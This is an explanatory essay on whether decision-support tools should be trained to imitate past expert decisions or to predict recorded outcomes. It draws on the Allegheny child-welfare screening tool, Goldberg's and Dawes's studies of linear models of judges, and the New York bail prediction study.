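# What Decision-Support Tools Should Predict: Past Human Decisions, Outcomes, or What Their Users Miss

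## What a decision-support tool predicts, and for whom

A decision-support tool is software that gives a prediction about a case to the person who will decide it. Judges get estimates of how likely a defendant is to be arrested again if released, doctors get estimates of a patient's risk of disease, and child-protection workers get estimates of the danger to a child.

To build most such tools, developers start with a file of past cases, such as several years of hospital admissions. For each case, they collect the facts that were on record when somebody had to decide. They then attach a label, which is the recorded value of whatever they want the tool to predict, such as whether the patient came back within a month. A learning algorithm searches for the formula that best predicts the labels from the facts. In logistic regression, one of the simplest methods and still common, the formula multiplies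 each fact by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Training means finding the weights that best fit the past labels. When a new case arrives, the software applies the formula to its facts and shows the user a score.

The prediction target is the quantity that builders train the tool to predict. They have to choose it before they can train the tool, and their choice often depends on what the database contains.

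### The notation

Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, use five letters for the pieces of the problem:

- X is the recorded facts about a case, such as a medical file, a credit history or earlier contacts with a public agency. The tool usually works from X alone.
- Z is private information: facts that the human decision-maker has and the tool lacks. A doctor may be holding a test result that has not reached the database.
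- D is the human decision, for instance to treat or not to treat.
- Y is an outcome that somebody recorded afterwards, such as a new arrest or a loan default.
- Y* (read "Y star") is the decision goal, the thing the user is trying to achieve or judge. Often nobody records it anywhere.

A bank wants to know whether an applicant is creditworthy, and it has data on defaults. A hospital wants to know which patients are sick enough to need extra care, and it has data on what each patient cost. Defaults and costs are proxies, which are recorded quantities that builders use as a tool's target in place of the goal. A target mismatch occurs when the target differs systematically from the goal.

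The usual accuracy test doesn't help find a mismatch between Y* and Y. Builders hold back some past cases, score them, and compare the scores with the labels, which shows how well the tool predicts Y. They can't compare the scores with Y* because nobody has recorded it. Guerdan and colleagues argue that the step from Y* to Y needs its own evidence, beyond evidence that the tool predicts Y well.

It also matters whether the decision can change the outcome. A doctor's treatment changes what happens to the patient, whereas guessing the price of a house doesn't change the price. The patient's record shows only what happened after the treatment, not what would have happened without it.

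### The Allegheny hotline

One of the most closely studied tools of this kind serves a hotline for suspected child maltreatment in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh and has 1.2 million inhabitants. The county receives about 15,000 such calls a year, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021).

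State law requires the county to investigate any of these calls that allege abuse as the law defines it. The county can choose whether to investigate the others, which mostly allege neglect. Giammarise (2017), in *Auditor praises Allegheny County's use of algorithm in child welfare screening*, reported more than 10,000 of these discretionary calls in 2016, about problems such as poor supervision, unsanitary homes, truancy and parents' substance abuse. For each one, a call screener recommends either sending an investigator ("screening in" the call) or not ("screening out"), and a supervisor reviews the recommendation. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, examined almost 80,000 discretionary calls from 2010 to 2019 and found that the county screened in 44% of them.

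An investigator then visits the home, talks to teachers and relatives, and must reach a conclusion within 60 days. The county may offer the family services or open a case for longer monitoring. If the child is in serious and unresolved danger, a court can order the child removed from home. In the same data, only 9% of the discretionary calls that led to an investigation also led to a removal within three months.

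Until August 2016, screeners relied on professional judgement. They could look up a family in the county's data warehouse, which links child-protection files with records from the courts, the jail and other public services, but they had little guidance on how to weigh what they found. They also did not learn how their decisions turned out, so, as Rittenhouse and colleagues note, they had little opportunity to improve.

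In that month the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. Its developers had started with nearly 77,000 reports made between 2010 and 2014 and 800 recorded facts, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024). The first version was a logistic regression. The department's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool, Frequently-Asked Questions* (2018) describes two scores for each child: the risk of removal within two years if the county investigated, and the risk of a new report within two years if it did not. Screeners saw the highest score. The department's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) methodology report explains that the county later dropped the second score because new reports turned out to be less strongly linked to serious abuse and neglect, the outcome the department cared about.

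The tool now predicts a single event, a court-ordered removal within two years of the call, assuming the county investigates. The software computes a score from 1 to 20 for every child in the home and shows the screener the highest. Investigators never see the score. Race is not among the inputs. At the two ends of the scale, the screener gets a recommendation instead of a number. The cutoffs have changed over the years. In the department's 2024 account, the default is "screen in" for a score of 18 or more in a household with a child under 16, and "screen out" for a score of 12 or less where every child is at least seven. The department reports that supervisors regularly override these defaults, meaning they decide against the tool's recommendation.

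So X is the contents of the data warehouse, Z is mainly what the caller says, D is the choice to screen in or out, and Y is removal within two years. Y* is harder to define, but "whether this child is at risk" is close. Y and Y* are easy to confuse. On its web page about the *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the department describes the score as the likelihood of "a child experiencing harm within two years", although the label is removal. Removal was chosen because it is the most serious result a call can have, which makes it depend less than other outcomes on one worker's habits. But De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that many risks to a child never lead to removal, because the county has other ways of reducing them.

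The department designed the tool to work alongside screeners, hoping that the two together would produce better decisions than either alone, which researchers call complementarity. This is reasonable on its face, because the screener hears the call and the software can combine hundreds of records that nobody on a shift has time to read. Other agencies are now trying the same thing. In 2026 the federal government awarded $6 million to ten jurisdictions to pilot predictive tools in child welfare, some of them for sorting hotline calls, according to StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions*. The official in charge stressed that the projects were for "decision support, not decision making".

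### Three invented families

Suppose three calls come in on one afternoon. The families and all the numbers are made up.

A neighbour calls about family A, whose children are often cold and hungry. The record shows a lapsed benefit claim and the mother's treatment for depression. The family needs help soon, but no court would consider removing the children.

Family B has a long record, with eight earlier reports, a father who has been in jail, and an older child who once spent a year in foster care. Today a caller from the school reports missed days and adds that the father left two years ago, a grandmother has moved in, and the children seem well.

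Family C arrived in the county in the spring and has almost no record. The caller is anonymous and vague. The screener closes the call, as screeners have always done with calls like this, so nobody visits the family.

Now take, for each family, 100 past calls about families with similar records.

| Family | Past calls screened in | Removals among those | Imitation score | Outcome score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
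| A | 80 of 100 | 2 | 0.80 | 2/80 = 0.025 |
| B | 50 of 100 | 15 | 0.50 | 15/50 = 0.30 |
| C | 0 of 100 | no data | 0.00 | 0.05, by extrapolation |

An imitation model is trained to predict the decisions experts made in past cases. Here it estimates P(D = 1 | X), the probability that a screener would send an investigator given the family's record, and ranks the families in the order A, B, C. An outcome model predicts an event recorded after the decision. It estimates P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), the probability of a removal given the record and an investigation, and ranks them B, C, A.

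Family A ranks first when the model predicts past screening decisions and last when it predicts removals. Past screeners mostly acted when they heard about hungry children, so D reflects some of what they heard on the telephone, if only as an average over families with similar records. The outcome model uses none of that information, and improving it would not move family A up, because a perfect forecast of removals would give this family a zero. Whether that is a fault depends on Y*. Someone who thinks that investigators should visit only where there is danger might accept family A's low ranking, provided the family gets help some other way.

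Many families like this one come to the department's attention with unmet needs that pose no risk to the child's safety, according to its *Fiscal Year 2026-27 Needs-Based Plan & Budget* (2025). Since 2023 the department has offered such families help during an investigation. In the 2024–25 fiscal year 1,759 families received it, and the county never opened a case for 78% of them. De-Arteaga and colleagues also trained both kinds of model on 46,544 of the county's own calls. Among the quarter of investigated calls that each model scored highest, the imitation model found substantially more families to whom the county later offered services, and the outcome model found many more calls that were followed by a child's removal. They could compare the models only on calls that screeners had sent for investigation, so the comparison has no bearing on families like C.

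Neither model accounts for the reassuring facts about Family B, because those facts came over the telephone and both scores are based only on the record. An outcome score of 0.30 may be exactly right on average for families with that record and still be far too high for Family B. A screener who listened to the call has a good reason to override the score.

Family C has no label, because a removal follows an investigation and nobody investigated. If the child in family C were going hungry, nobody at the county would know, and the training data would look the same. This is the problem of selective labels, in which people see an outcome only in the cases where somebody made a particular decision. The 0.05 in the table is what the formula happens to yield for a kind of family that was absent from the labelled cases. Statisticians can correct for a lopsided sample by giving extra weight to the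 kinds of family that screeners seldom investigate, but the labelled cases must include at least a few of them. Here there are none, and another ten years of calls handled the same way would not add any.

The imitation model does have a label for family C, because somebody always decides. Its score of zero reflects what screeners have done before, whether or not they were right. The county's abandoned second score was in effect another way to avoid missing labels, since a new report can come in about a family that nobody has visited. But it predicted something further from what the department wanted to know.

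### Four answers

There are four main answers to the question of what such a tool should predict.

1. It should predict the decision an expert would make, since experts act on goals and facts that the database leaves out.
2. It should predict an outcome recorded later, so that what happened to past families can correct the experts where they went wrong.
3. It should predict the effect of acting, that is, how much better off this child would be with a visit than without one.
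4. It should predict whatever adds most to the user's own judgement, even at some cost to the tool's accuracy when it works alone.

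## The case for imitating expert decisions

The case for imitating experts is strongest where nobody records outcomes. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, gave the example of a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who estimates from a telephone call how likely the caller is to attempt suicide. The psychologist only occasionally learns what happened to a caller. Without a record of outcomes, a statistician cannot fit a formula that predicts them, but Goldberg thought that a formula fitted to the psychologist's own estimates might improve on those estimates.

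To copy a psychologist's judgment, a researcher collects the psychologist's ratings of past cases, codes the facts of each case as numbers, and fits a linear regression that predicts the ratings from the facts. The fitted weights describe how the psychologist usually weighs those facts. The researcher then uses the formula in place of the psychologist to rate new cases. This method, called judgmental bootstrapping, does not use outcomes at any stage. It is unrelated to the bootstrap, a resampling technique in statistics.

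The regression can be more accurate than the psychologist it imitates because people are inconsistent. A psychologist who sees the same file on two days may rate it differently because of tiredness, boredom or distraction. This variation has nothing to do with the caller, so it can only make the ratings less accurate. The regression removes it and keeps the psychologist's usual weighting of the facts. But the regression also leaves out anything the psychologist knows that a weighted sum of coded facts can't express, so it isn't obvious in advance which will be more accurate.

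### The lens model equation

An equation that psychologists worked out in 1964 separates the two effects. Imagine fitting two formulas to the same facts, one to predict the truth about each case and one to predict the judge's ratings. Then

r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1−R_e²)·√(1−R_s²)

where every letter stands for a correlation:

- r_a is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between the ratings and the truth.
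- R_e is the predictability of the environment: how closely the best linear formula tracks the truth.
- R_s is the judge's consistency: how closely the linear copy tracks the judge's own ratings.
- G is the match between the two formulas' predictions. It equals 1 if the judge weighs the facts in the best proportions.
- C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave over. It is positive if the judge knows something true that the copy misses, such as a telling combination of symptoms or a fact that nobody coded.

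The equation follows from how regression works. If we scale the truth and the ratings to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, their correlation equals their covariance. We can then split each into the part its formula predicts and the part left over. The leftovers from a regression are uncorrelated with any weighted sum of the facts, so the correlation between truth and ratings is the covariance of the two predicted parts plus the covariance of the two leftover parts. The predicted parts have standard deviations R_e and R_s, and the leftovers have √(1−R_e²) and √(1−R_s²). Multiplying each pair of standard deviations by the matching correlation, G for the predicted parts and C for the leftovers, gives the two terms.

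The copy is the predicted part of the ratings on its own. It is perfectly consistent, so R_s becomes 1, the C term vanishes, and the copy's accuracy is G·R_e. Its advantage over the judge is therefore

G·R_e·(1−R_s) − C·√(1−R_e²)·√(1−R_s²)

or the gain from consistency minus the loss of whatever the formula could not express.

Goldberg meant the method for tasks without known answers, but he needed a task with known answers to test this. He used 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics who had each filled in a personality questionnaire that yields 11 scores. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists used only these scores to rate how likely each patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic, and Goldberg compared their ratings with the patients' recorded diagnoses. It looked like a hard test for a linear model of their judgments, because clinicians believed that accurate ratings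 depended on reading patterns across the scores.

For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, R_e 0.46, R_s 0.77 and C 0.08. The consistent part of the judgement contributes 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.77 = 0.24 to accuracy, and the unexpressed knowledge contributes 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64 = 0.05. Their sum is close to the 0.28 that Goldberg reports, with the small difference due to averaging and rounding. The copy's accuracy is 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31. Perfect consistency raised it by about 0.07, but leaving out what the psychologists saw in the patterns lowered it by about 0.05.

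The gain was small but widespread, with 86% of the copies beating the psychologist they came from. When Goldberg fitted the copies to only a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, 72% still beat their psychologist. But a linear formula fitted to the actual diagnoses reached 0.46, so copying achieved only a small part of the improvement possible with the 11 scores.

Goldberg also averaged the 29 ratings of each patient. This average had an accuracy of 0.35, better than the typical copy, while a copy of the average had an accuracy of 0.33. Averaging had already cancelled out most of the individual noise (R_s was 0.89), so the copy had little left to remove and lost more of the pattern-reading, for which C was now 0.13. Goldberg concluded that pooling several judges may generally work better than modelling one. But pooling needs every judge to look at every case, so on this evidence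 a copy is a substitute for a panel that takes less work.

### Random weights

In 1971, Goldberg's colleague Robyn Dawes said that copies succeed because they extract the valid principles an expert follows and discard the expert's lapses in following them. He withdrew this explanation a year later in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972), writing "I was wrong." He had asked an assistant to build formulas with random weights. The assistant fixed only the sign of each weight, so that a higher aptitude score, for example, always counted in a student's favour, and chose its size at random, 10,000 times for each data set. Dawes also tried giving every fact the same weight.

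In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes later reported the results for five tasks as correlations with the true answer.

| Task | Judge | Copy of judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Best linear formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
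| Student grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Later ratings by professors | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Values of drawn ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The copies beat the judges in all five rows. Random weights did about as well as the copies or better in four of them, and equal weights beat the copies in all five. This is because changing the weights in a weighted sum changes the result little, provided the signs stay right. If X and Y are uncorrelated and have equal variance, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still have a correlation of 0.80. A formula that uses the right variables with the right signs is therefore close to the best one, wherever its weights came from.

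This suggests that most of the copy's advantage comes from applying any sensible formula consistently, and little from the particular weights it learned from the experts. The experts' knowledge still matters for choosing what goes into the formula. In one study Dawes describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded what they saw, and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula based on the features the same doctors had coded did. Dawes took this as typical of experts, who know what to look for but are bad at combining it into an overall judgment.

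A checklist with equal weights is also an alternative to imitation when outcomes aren't recorded, since neither method needs them. But someone has to choose the facts on the checklist and decide whether each one should raise or lower the score. That is easy for 11 test scores but would be much harder for the 800 recorded facts that the developers of the Allegheny tool began with. Fitting a model to past decisions has the advantage there, because it determines the direction of each fact automatically.

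### How large the gain is

*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) pooled 35 studies covering 52 tasks, ranging from assessing intensive-care patients to choosing life-insurance salesmen. A linear model of the judge's decisions was more accurate than the judge in 42 of the 52 tasks. The model's average advantage was 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.13. The advantage was 0.12 for novices, mostly students, and 0.03 for experts. The interval for experts ran from −0.07 to 0.10, so it is unclear whether copying experts improves accuracy.

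When Kaufmann and Wittmann correct for measurement error and similar distortions, the average advantage rises to 0.23, and experts now gain slightly more than novices (0.22 against 0.17). They consider the corrected figures more accurate, but these figures come from a smaller set of tasks and estimate what the correlations would be with cleaner measurements than the studies had. An agency that copied its own staff's decisions would probably see a gain closer to the uncorrected one in its records.

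*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007), an earlier and broader review, also found that copies were more accurate than judges on average. Across 259 task settings from 78 papers, mean accuracy was 0.64 for the copies and 0.55 for the judges. The copy's advantage was smaller when judges had more expertise, and also when they had to find or infer the facts themselves instead of being given them. C averaged 0.17 in the settings with experts and 0.03 in those with novices, so the experts had more knowledge that a linear copy would miss.

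A hotline screener is experienced and has to draw the facts out of a caller, both of which reduce the expected benefit. As Dawes acknowledged in 1972, the studies he reviewed also gave the person and the formula the same codable information. They show that formulas are better at combining a given set of facts, but not what happens when the person has private information as well.

### Learning from many experts

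Goldberg copied one psychologist at a time. A current imitation model usually learns from the decisions of hundreds of people, each of whom handled different cases, and this gives it some of the benefit of a panel. (Economists have built such a model of New York judges, which the next section describes.)

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) shows when a model of this kind can outperform every expert it learned from. If the model chooses each action as often as the experts did, its expected performance is the average of theirs, which can't exceed that of the best expert. Always choosing the most common action instead amounts to a majority vote, which can outperform every individual expert.

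Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess, with models that learned to predict the next move from records of human games without being told which moves were good. Models trained only on players rated up to 1,000 or up to 1,300 both played at about 1,500 when made to pick their most probable move nearly every time. A model trained on players rated up to 1,500 showed no such improvement, and Zhang and colleagues think the reason is that its training games were less varied. A weak player is roughly a stronger player who makes scattered blunders, and picking the most probable move works like a vote that removes them. The same method can't turn a 1,500-rated player into a 2,000-rated one. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds two other ways for a model to outperform the experts it imitates, by learning which expert to follow on which kind of question or by combining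 what different experts know. Variety in the training data also helps with these.

In the invented hotline data, screeners sent an investigator to 80 of 100 families like family A. A tool that recommends the usual decision would recommend sending one to all 100. That would correct the other 20 decisions if they were lapses by a tired screener, but it would override good judgement if the callers had said something reassuring, and the recorded decisions don't show which was the case.

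In *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, Matsson, Litman and Johansson (2025) sorted patients into groups that doctors had treated similarly and had a model recommend the most common treatment in each group. For 1,565 patients with rheumatoid arthritis, they estimate that following these recommendations would have lowered the average disease score from 11.1 to 9.3, where 10 is the border between low and moderate disease activity. For 11,482 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the estimates correspond to survival of about 87% instead of 86%, and the ranges around the two figures overlap.

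These estimates come from past records, since no patient has received treatment on the model's advice. The method gives extra weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the model would have recommended, so it works only if there are enough such patients. This gives imitation a practical advantage that Goldberg did not discuss. An imitation model recommends things that doctors often do, so the records can at least provide a usable estimate of how well it would work. In the arthritis data, the estimate for the imitation model had the statistical weight of 406 patients. Matsson and colleagues also trained four models to search the outcome data for better treatments, and those estimates had the weight of between three and seven patients. In the sepsis data, even a policy of choosing treatments at random got an estimated score of 97.9 out of 100, based on the weight of fewer than two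 patients.

The estimates also assume that the records contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the result, and Matsson and colleagues acknowledge that some of this information may be missing. If doctors departed from the usual treatment mainly for patients who looked sicker than their charts showed, the usual treatment will appear better than it is.

Other recent medical studies model clinicians' decisions only to represent current practice while they develop or evaluate treatment policies of another kind. *ALPACA* (2026) trains a neural network on the drugs that clinicians prescribed to patients in an Alzheimer's study, and *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) models doctors' dosing decisions.

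### What decisions record and outcomes don't

Every past case has a decision, even when its outcome is missing. In Allegheny County, an outcome model can learn only from the roughly 35,000 discretionary calls that screeners sent for investigation, while an imitation model can also learn from the larger number they closed. The screener's decision is also on file the same day, but it takes two years to find out whether a child was removed from home within that time. An imitation model can therefore be updated sooner when a law or policy changes.

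Decisions can also reflect aims that no recorded outcome measures, such as getting help to families like family A. This is probably why De-Arteaga and colleagues' imitation model did better than their outcome model at finding families who needed services. To make an outcome model reflect these aims, a developer has to list them in advance and find a recorded event for each. An imitation model learns them from past decisions, with whatever weight people gave each one.

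In some tasks, the tool has to predict a judgement, because no later event will reveal whether a comment breaks a forum's rules or whether a news report is neutral. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, 2026) describes an automated judge of AI-written news that is calibrated to experts' ratings. On neutrality, two experts agreed at 0.72, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The automated judge scored 0.86 out of 1 against the experts' consensus, on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. On the quality of sources, it substantially outperformed leading AI models that had not been calibrated this way.

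Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested whether software could apply a rule to plain facts reported by people, so that nobody had to judge whether the rule was broken. They made up four codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in an apartment building, and guidelines for online comments. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each code, they had 20 people label each of 2,000 photographs or short texts under each of two conditions. In one, people saw no rule and said whether each of the three features was present, and the researchers counted a violation if any of them was. In the other, people read the rule and said whether the item broke it.

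The factual labels produced more violations under all four codes, although the two methods should logically agree. The average difference was below 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs. For meals, the two groups differed significantly on 38% of the photographs, and on 63% of those where people disagreed about the facts. Telling the first group what the questions were for did not remove the gap. People who knew they were judging a violation seem to have given the benefit of the doubt in close cases, perhaps because a wrong accusation, unlike a wrong description, does harm.

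Models trained on the factual labels therefore flagged more items that people did not consider violations. Training on these labels reduced accuracy as much as corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels did. The participants were online workers applying invented rules, so the gap may differ for officials applying real ones. But the result is good evidence that a tool meant to reproduce people's judgements should be trained on those judgements.

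The work of Balagopalan and colleagues is weaker support for learning from old case files. They recommend collecting fresh judgements, under conditions that limit bias, rather than replicating historical decisions. A past decision may also reflect a full caseload or a shortage of investigators that day, and a model trained on it will learn their effects as part of the standard.

### Errors that experts share

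The main objection to imitation is that it copies the experts' mistakes along with their skill. That depends on whether the mistakes are individual or shared.

Suppose every screener overrates the danger in families with a jail record by 10 points on a 100-point scale, and each rating also has an independent random error of about 20 points. The mean squared error of a single rating is 10² + 20² = 500, so a typical error is about 22 points. For the average of n ratings, it is 10² + 20²/n. With 100 ratings that is 104, a typical error of about 10 points. Even with a million ratings, the typical error is still 10 points, because averaging doesn't reduce the error that all the ratings share. Cronbach and Gleser, whom Goldberg quotes, pointed out in 1965 that if the judges share a misconception about the value of some piece of information, the simulation will reproduce it.

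Goldberg's own data give an idea of how much this can matter. Copying raised the typical psychologist from 0.28 to 0.31. Averaging all 29 psychologists before copying, which removes most of their individual quirks, raised this to 0.33. The best weights for the same 11 scores gave 0.46. The remaining gap of 0.13 comes from weights that the psychologists got wrong as a group, and it is more than twice the 0.05 gained by copying and averaging.

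Defenders of imitation can reply that the labels needn't come from ordinary practice. An agency could have several experienced people judge the same old cases without time pressure, and hide details such as names that might prejudice them. It could also combine expert decisions with outcomes, as a later section describes. Fresh judgements cost more, and they help mainly with biases that somebody already suspects.

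The objection is also more serious for some decision goals than for others. If nearly everyone who reads a building's rule agrees that a certain dog is allowed, it is hard to say what it would mean for all of them to be mistaken. But a whole profession can be wrong about whether a child is in danger. If screeners are wrong to close every call about families like family C, an imitation model will repeat the error and give it a high probability, and nobody will notice without finding out what happened to the children.

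## The case for predicting recorded outcomes

Supporters of outcome models start from the same objection, that imitation models reproduce the errors experts share. They argue that only outcomes can show where those errors are.

*Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2021) reviews the evidence on American judges. In one study, judges in Essex County, New Jersey, recorded in the late 1970s how likely they thought each of 960 defendants was to reoffend. Their predictions had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the defendants' records 20 years later. In another study, judges in Louisiana gave sentences about 6% longer after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost.

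The football effect is a minor problem for imitation, because a model fitted to thousands of sentences would mostly average it out. The low correlation is harder to interpret, because it could come from scattered lapses, from mistakes that judges share, or from the difficulty of predicting 20 years of somebody's life. Comparing a model trained on outcomes with one trained on the experts' decisions in the same cases helps tell these explanations apart, and a study of bail in New York City has both models.

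### The New York bail study

Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. New York law at the time required judges to consider only whether the defendant would come back to court. This made bail an unusually good case for an outcome model, because courts record the one outcome that judges were supposed to consider.

For *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues obtained the records of 758,027 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013 whose cases led to a release decision. They set some aside for a final check and worked with 554,689. Judges released 73.6% of these defendants, and 15.2% of those released failed to appear in court. In the paper's New York results, "crime" means a missed court date unless stated otherwise.

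They trained a model to predict missed court dates from the defendant's current charge, criminal record and age, but not race. The method, gradient-boosted decision trees, adds up the outputs of many small flowcharts, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. They then tested the model on about 111,000 defendants it had not been trained on.

Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model ranked in the riskiest 1%. Of those released, 56.3% missed a court date and 62.7% were arrested again. So the judges were not picking out safe defendants whom the model had wrongly ranked as risky. But they may have judged the risk correctly and accepted it because they thought jail was too harsh a way to prevent a missed court date.

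The records alone can't settle this, because of selective labels: nobody knows whether the defendants in jail would have come back to court.

### Using lenient and strict judges

Kleinberg and colleagues worked around the problem by comparing judges with one another. A defendant's judge depends largely on who is working that day. Lenient and strict judges therefore get similar defendants on average within the same courthouse, month and day of the week, and the recorded facts about their cases support this.

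Of every 1,000 defendants, the most lenient fifth of judges released 829. The next most lenient fifth released about 763, so they detained 66 more. If judges detain people in order of risk and differ only in how much risk they accept, these 66 should be the riskiest people the most lenient judges released. All 66 could have come from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only about 22 did. The rest came from throughout the range of predicted risk.

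To find out whose ranking was better, Kleinberg and colleagues started with the 829 people released by the lenient judges and removed the 66 with the highest predicted risk, as if they had been detained. They then counted the missed court dates among the remaining 763. They didn't have to guess any outcomes, because all 829 people had actually been released. Detaining those 66 would have reduced missed court dates by 20.1%, whereas the stricter judges' own choices reduced them by 9.9%. Matching the judges' 9.9% would have taken only 28 extra detentions under the model's ranking.

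This comparison would mislead if the lenient judges were unusually good at using private information. For example, they might have noticed something in the courtroom that identified the riskiest defendants, leaving an unusually safe group for the model to work on. A model trained only on defendants released by lenient judges would then be too optimistic about those released by strict judges. Kleinberg and colleagues trained such a model and found that its predictions matched how the defendants released by strict judges behaved.

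The method works only where judges differ. It can show what happens to people whom some judges release and others detain, but it gives no outcomes for people whom every judge detains. Similarly, differences between screeners at a child-protection hotline could help show what happens to families that only some screeners investigate, but not to family C, whose calls they all close.

### The simulated gains

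The comparison so far covers only additional detentions. A tool that ranked every defendant would also recommend releasing some people whom judges had jailed, and their outcomes are missing. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated those outcomes by assuming that these people would have behaved like released defendants with similar records.

On that assumption, detaining people strictly in order of predicted risk would have reduced missed court dates by 24.7% with the same number of people released. Or the city could have cut the share of defendants it detained from 26.4% to 15.4% with no more missed court dates. Logistic regression would also have done better than the judges, though the gain from the more complex model was 25% larger. The judges already had a recommendation based on a six-item checklist.

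The assumption about jailed defendants could be wrong. Suppose judges always detain young men with gang tattoos, which are a strong sign of risk but are never recorded. The simulation would treat these men like other young men and make releasing them look safer than it is. This is less of a worry because most of the gain comes from detaining high-risk people whom judges released, whose behaviour is known, and some gain remains even under very pessimistic assumptions about the people they jailed.

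For the worst case, Kleinberg and colleagues assumed that everyone the most lenient judges jailed would have missed court. They report that the model would still have reduced missed court dates by 14.4% at the same release rate, or detention by 18.5% at the same rate of missed court dates. The rates printed beside these percentages imply smaller reductions. Missed court dates fall from 11.3% to 10.5% of all defendants, a reduction of about 7%, and detention falls from 26.4% to 23.4%, a reduction of about 11%. Because the worst case is extreme, the true reductions are probably well above both sets of figures, but the lower figures are safer to quote as a minimum.

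All these gains also assume that judges follow the software in every case, which nobody expects with a decision-support tool. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that the real effect would be smaller if judges overruled good recommendations and larger if they overruled bad ones, and that only a trial could show which. (A later section covers what judges did when they were given real scores.) The 24.7% therefore measures how much better the ranking could be, not what would happen if a court bought the tool.

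They repeated the simulation on 151,461 people charged with felonies in 40 large urban counties across the country. Most of those counties ask judges to consider new crimes as well as missed court dates, so the model predicted whether either would happen. The gains were somewhat smaller: 18.8% less crime at the same release rate, or 24.5% fewer people in jail at the same crime rate.

### Aims the model left out

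Judges may care about things other than missed court dates, whatever the law requires. If so, a model could do better than they do on the one outcome it predicts and worse on the rest. Kleinberg and colleagues call this problem omitted payoff bias and checked for it in several ways.

Ranking defendants by their risk of missing court would also have reduced new arrests by 11.1%, arrests for violent crime by 15.0%, and arrests for murder, rape and robbery by 13.3%, with the same number of people released. The same people tend to be high risks for all of these. A model trained directly on murder, rape and robbery would have cut those arrests by 57.3% and slightly reduced missed court dates.

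Under the model's ranking, 90.1% of the people in jail would have been Black or Hispanic, against 88.9% under the judges. The model could match the judges' percentage and still prevent almost as many missed court dates. Missed court dates would still have fallen by 23.0% if each group's share of the jail population had to equal its share of all defendants.

Judges may have other aims that are harder to check, because the data contain nothing about defendants' jobs or families. A judge might, for example, release a single parent whom the model would detain. In 1981, an experiment in Philadelphia randomly gave 8 of 16 judges guidelines based on predicted risk, and those judges moved towards the guidelines. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that the judges would not have moved if their earlier decisions had already served their aims. This is weak evidence, because judges may also follow official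 guidelines out of deference.

The paper focuses on bail because judges have few possible aims when they decide it. It doesn't extend the argument to sentencing, where judges also weigh deterrence, retribution and remorse. Even if a model predicted reoffending better than a judge, that would not show that the judge's sentences were wrong.

### A model of the judges

Kleinberg and colleagues also trained an imitation model, which used the same facts about each defendant to predict whether a judge would grant release. They then repeated the exercise with the lenient judges' defendants, this time detaining the people it predicted judges were most likely to detain.

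The table compares three ways of choosing whom to detain. Each row starts from the people released by the most lenient fifth of judges and adds as many detentions as a stricter fifth made.

| Stricter group of judges | Extra detentions per 1,000 defendants | Fewer missed court dates: judges' own choices | Imitation model | Outcome model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second most lenient | 66 | 9.9% | 13.4% | 20.1% |
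| Third | 96 | 13.7% | 18.8% | 26.9% |
| Fourth | 135 | 20.6% | 25.4% | 34.9% |
| Strictest | 223 | 30.7% | 39.9% | 49.8% |

The imitation model beat the judges in every row, as Goldberg's work would suggest. Its improvement over them was between a third and a half as large as the outcome model's. In Goldberg's data, a model that copied a typical psychologist achieved only about a sixth of the outcome model's improvement.

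The imitation model's success is also evidence about the judges. A judge sees everything the model uses, plus details such as how the defendant behaves and dresses. If this private information helped on balance, the judges would have outperformed a model that imitated them without it. The model did better, so whatever led the judges to depart from their usual practice in particular cases made their predictions worse on balance. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that judges treat noise as signal. For instance, judges may give too much weight to eye contact and too little to a long record of missed court dates.

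Part of the advantage could have come from pooling many judges' decisions, which Goldberg found works better than copying one judge. To check, Kleinberg and colleagues trained separate models on individual judges with at least 5,000 cases each. These models also outperformed the judges' actual decisions, so pooling can't be the whole explanation.

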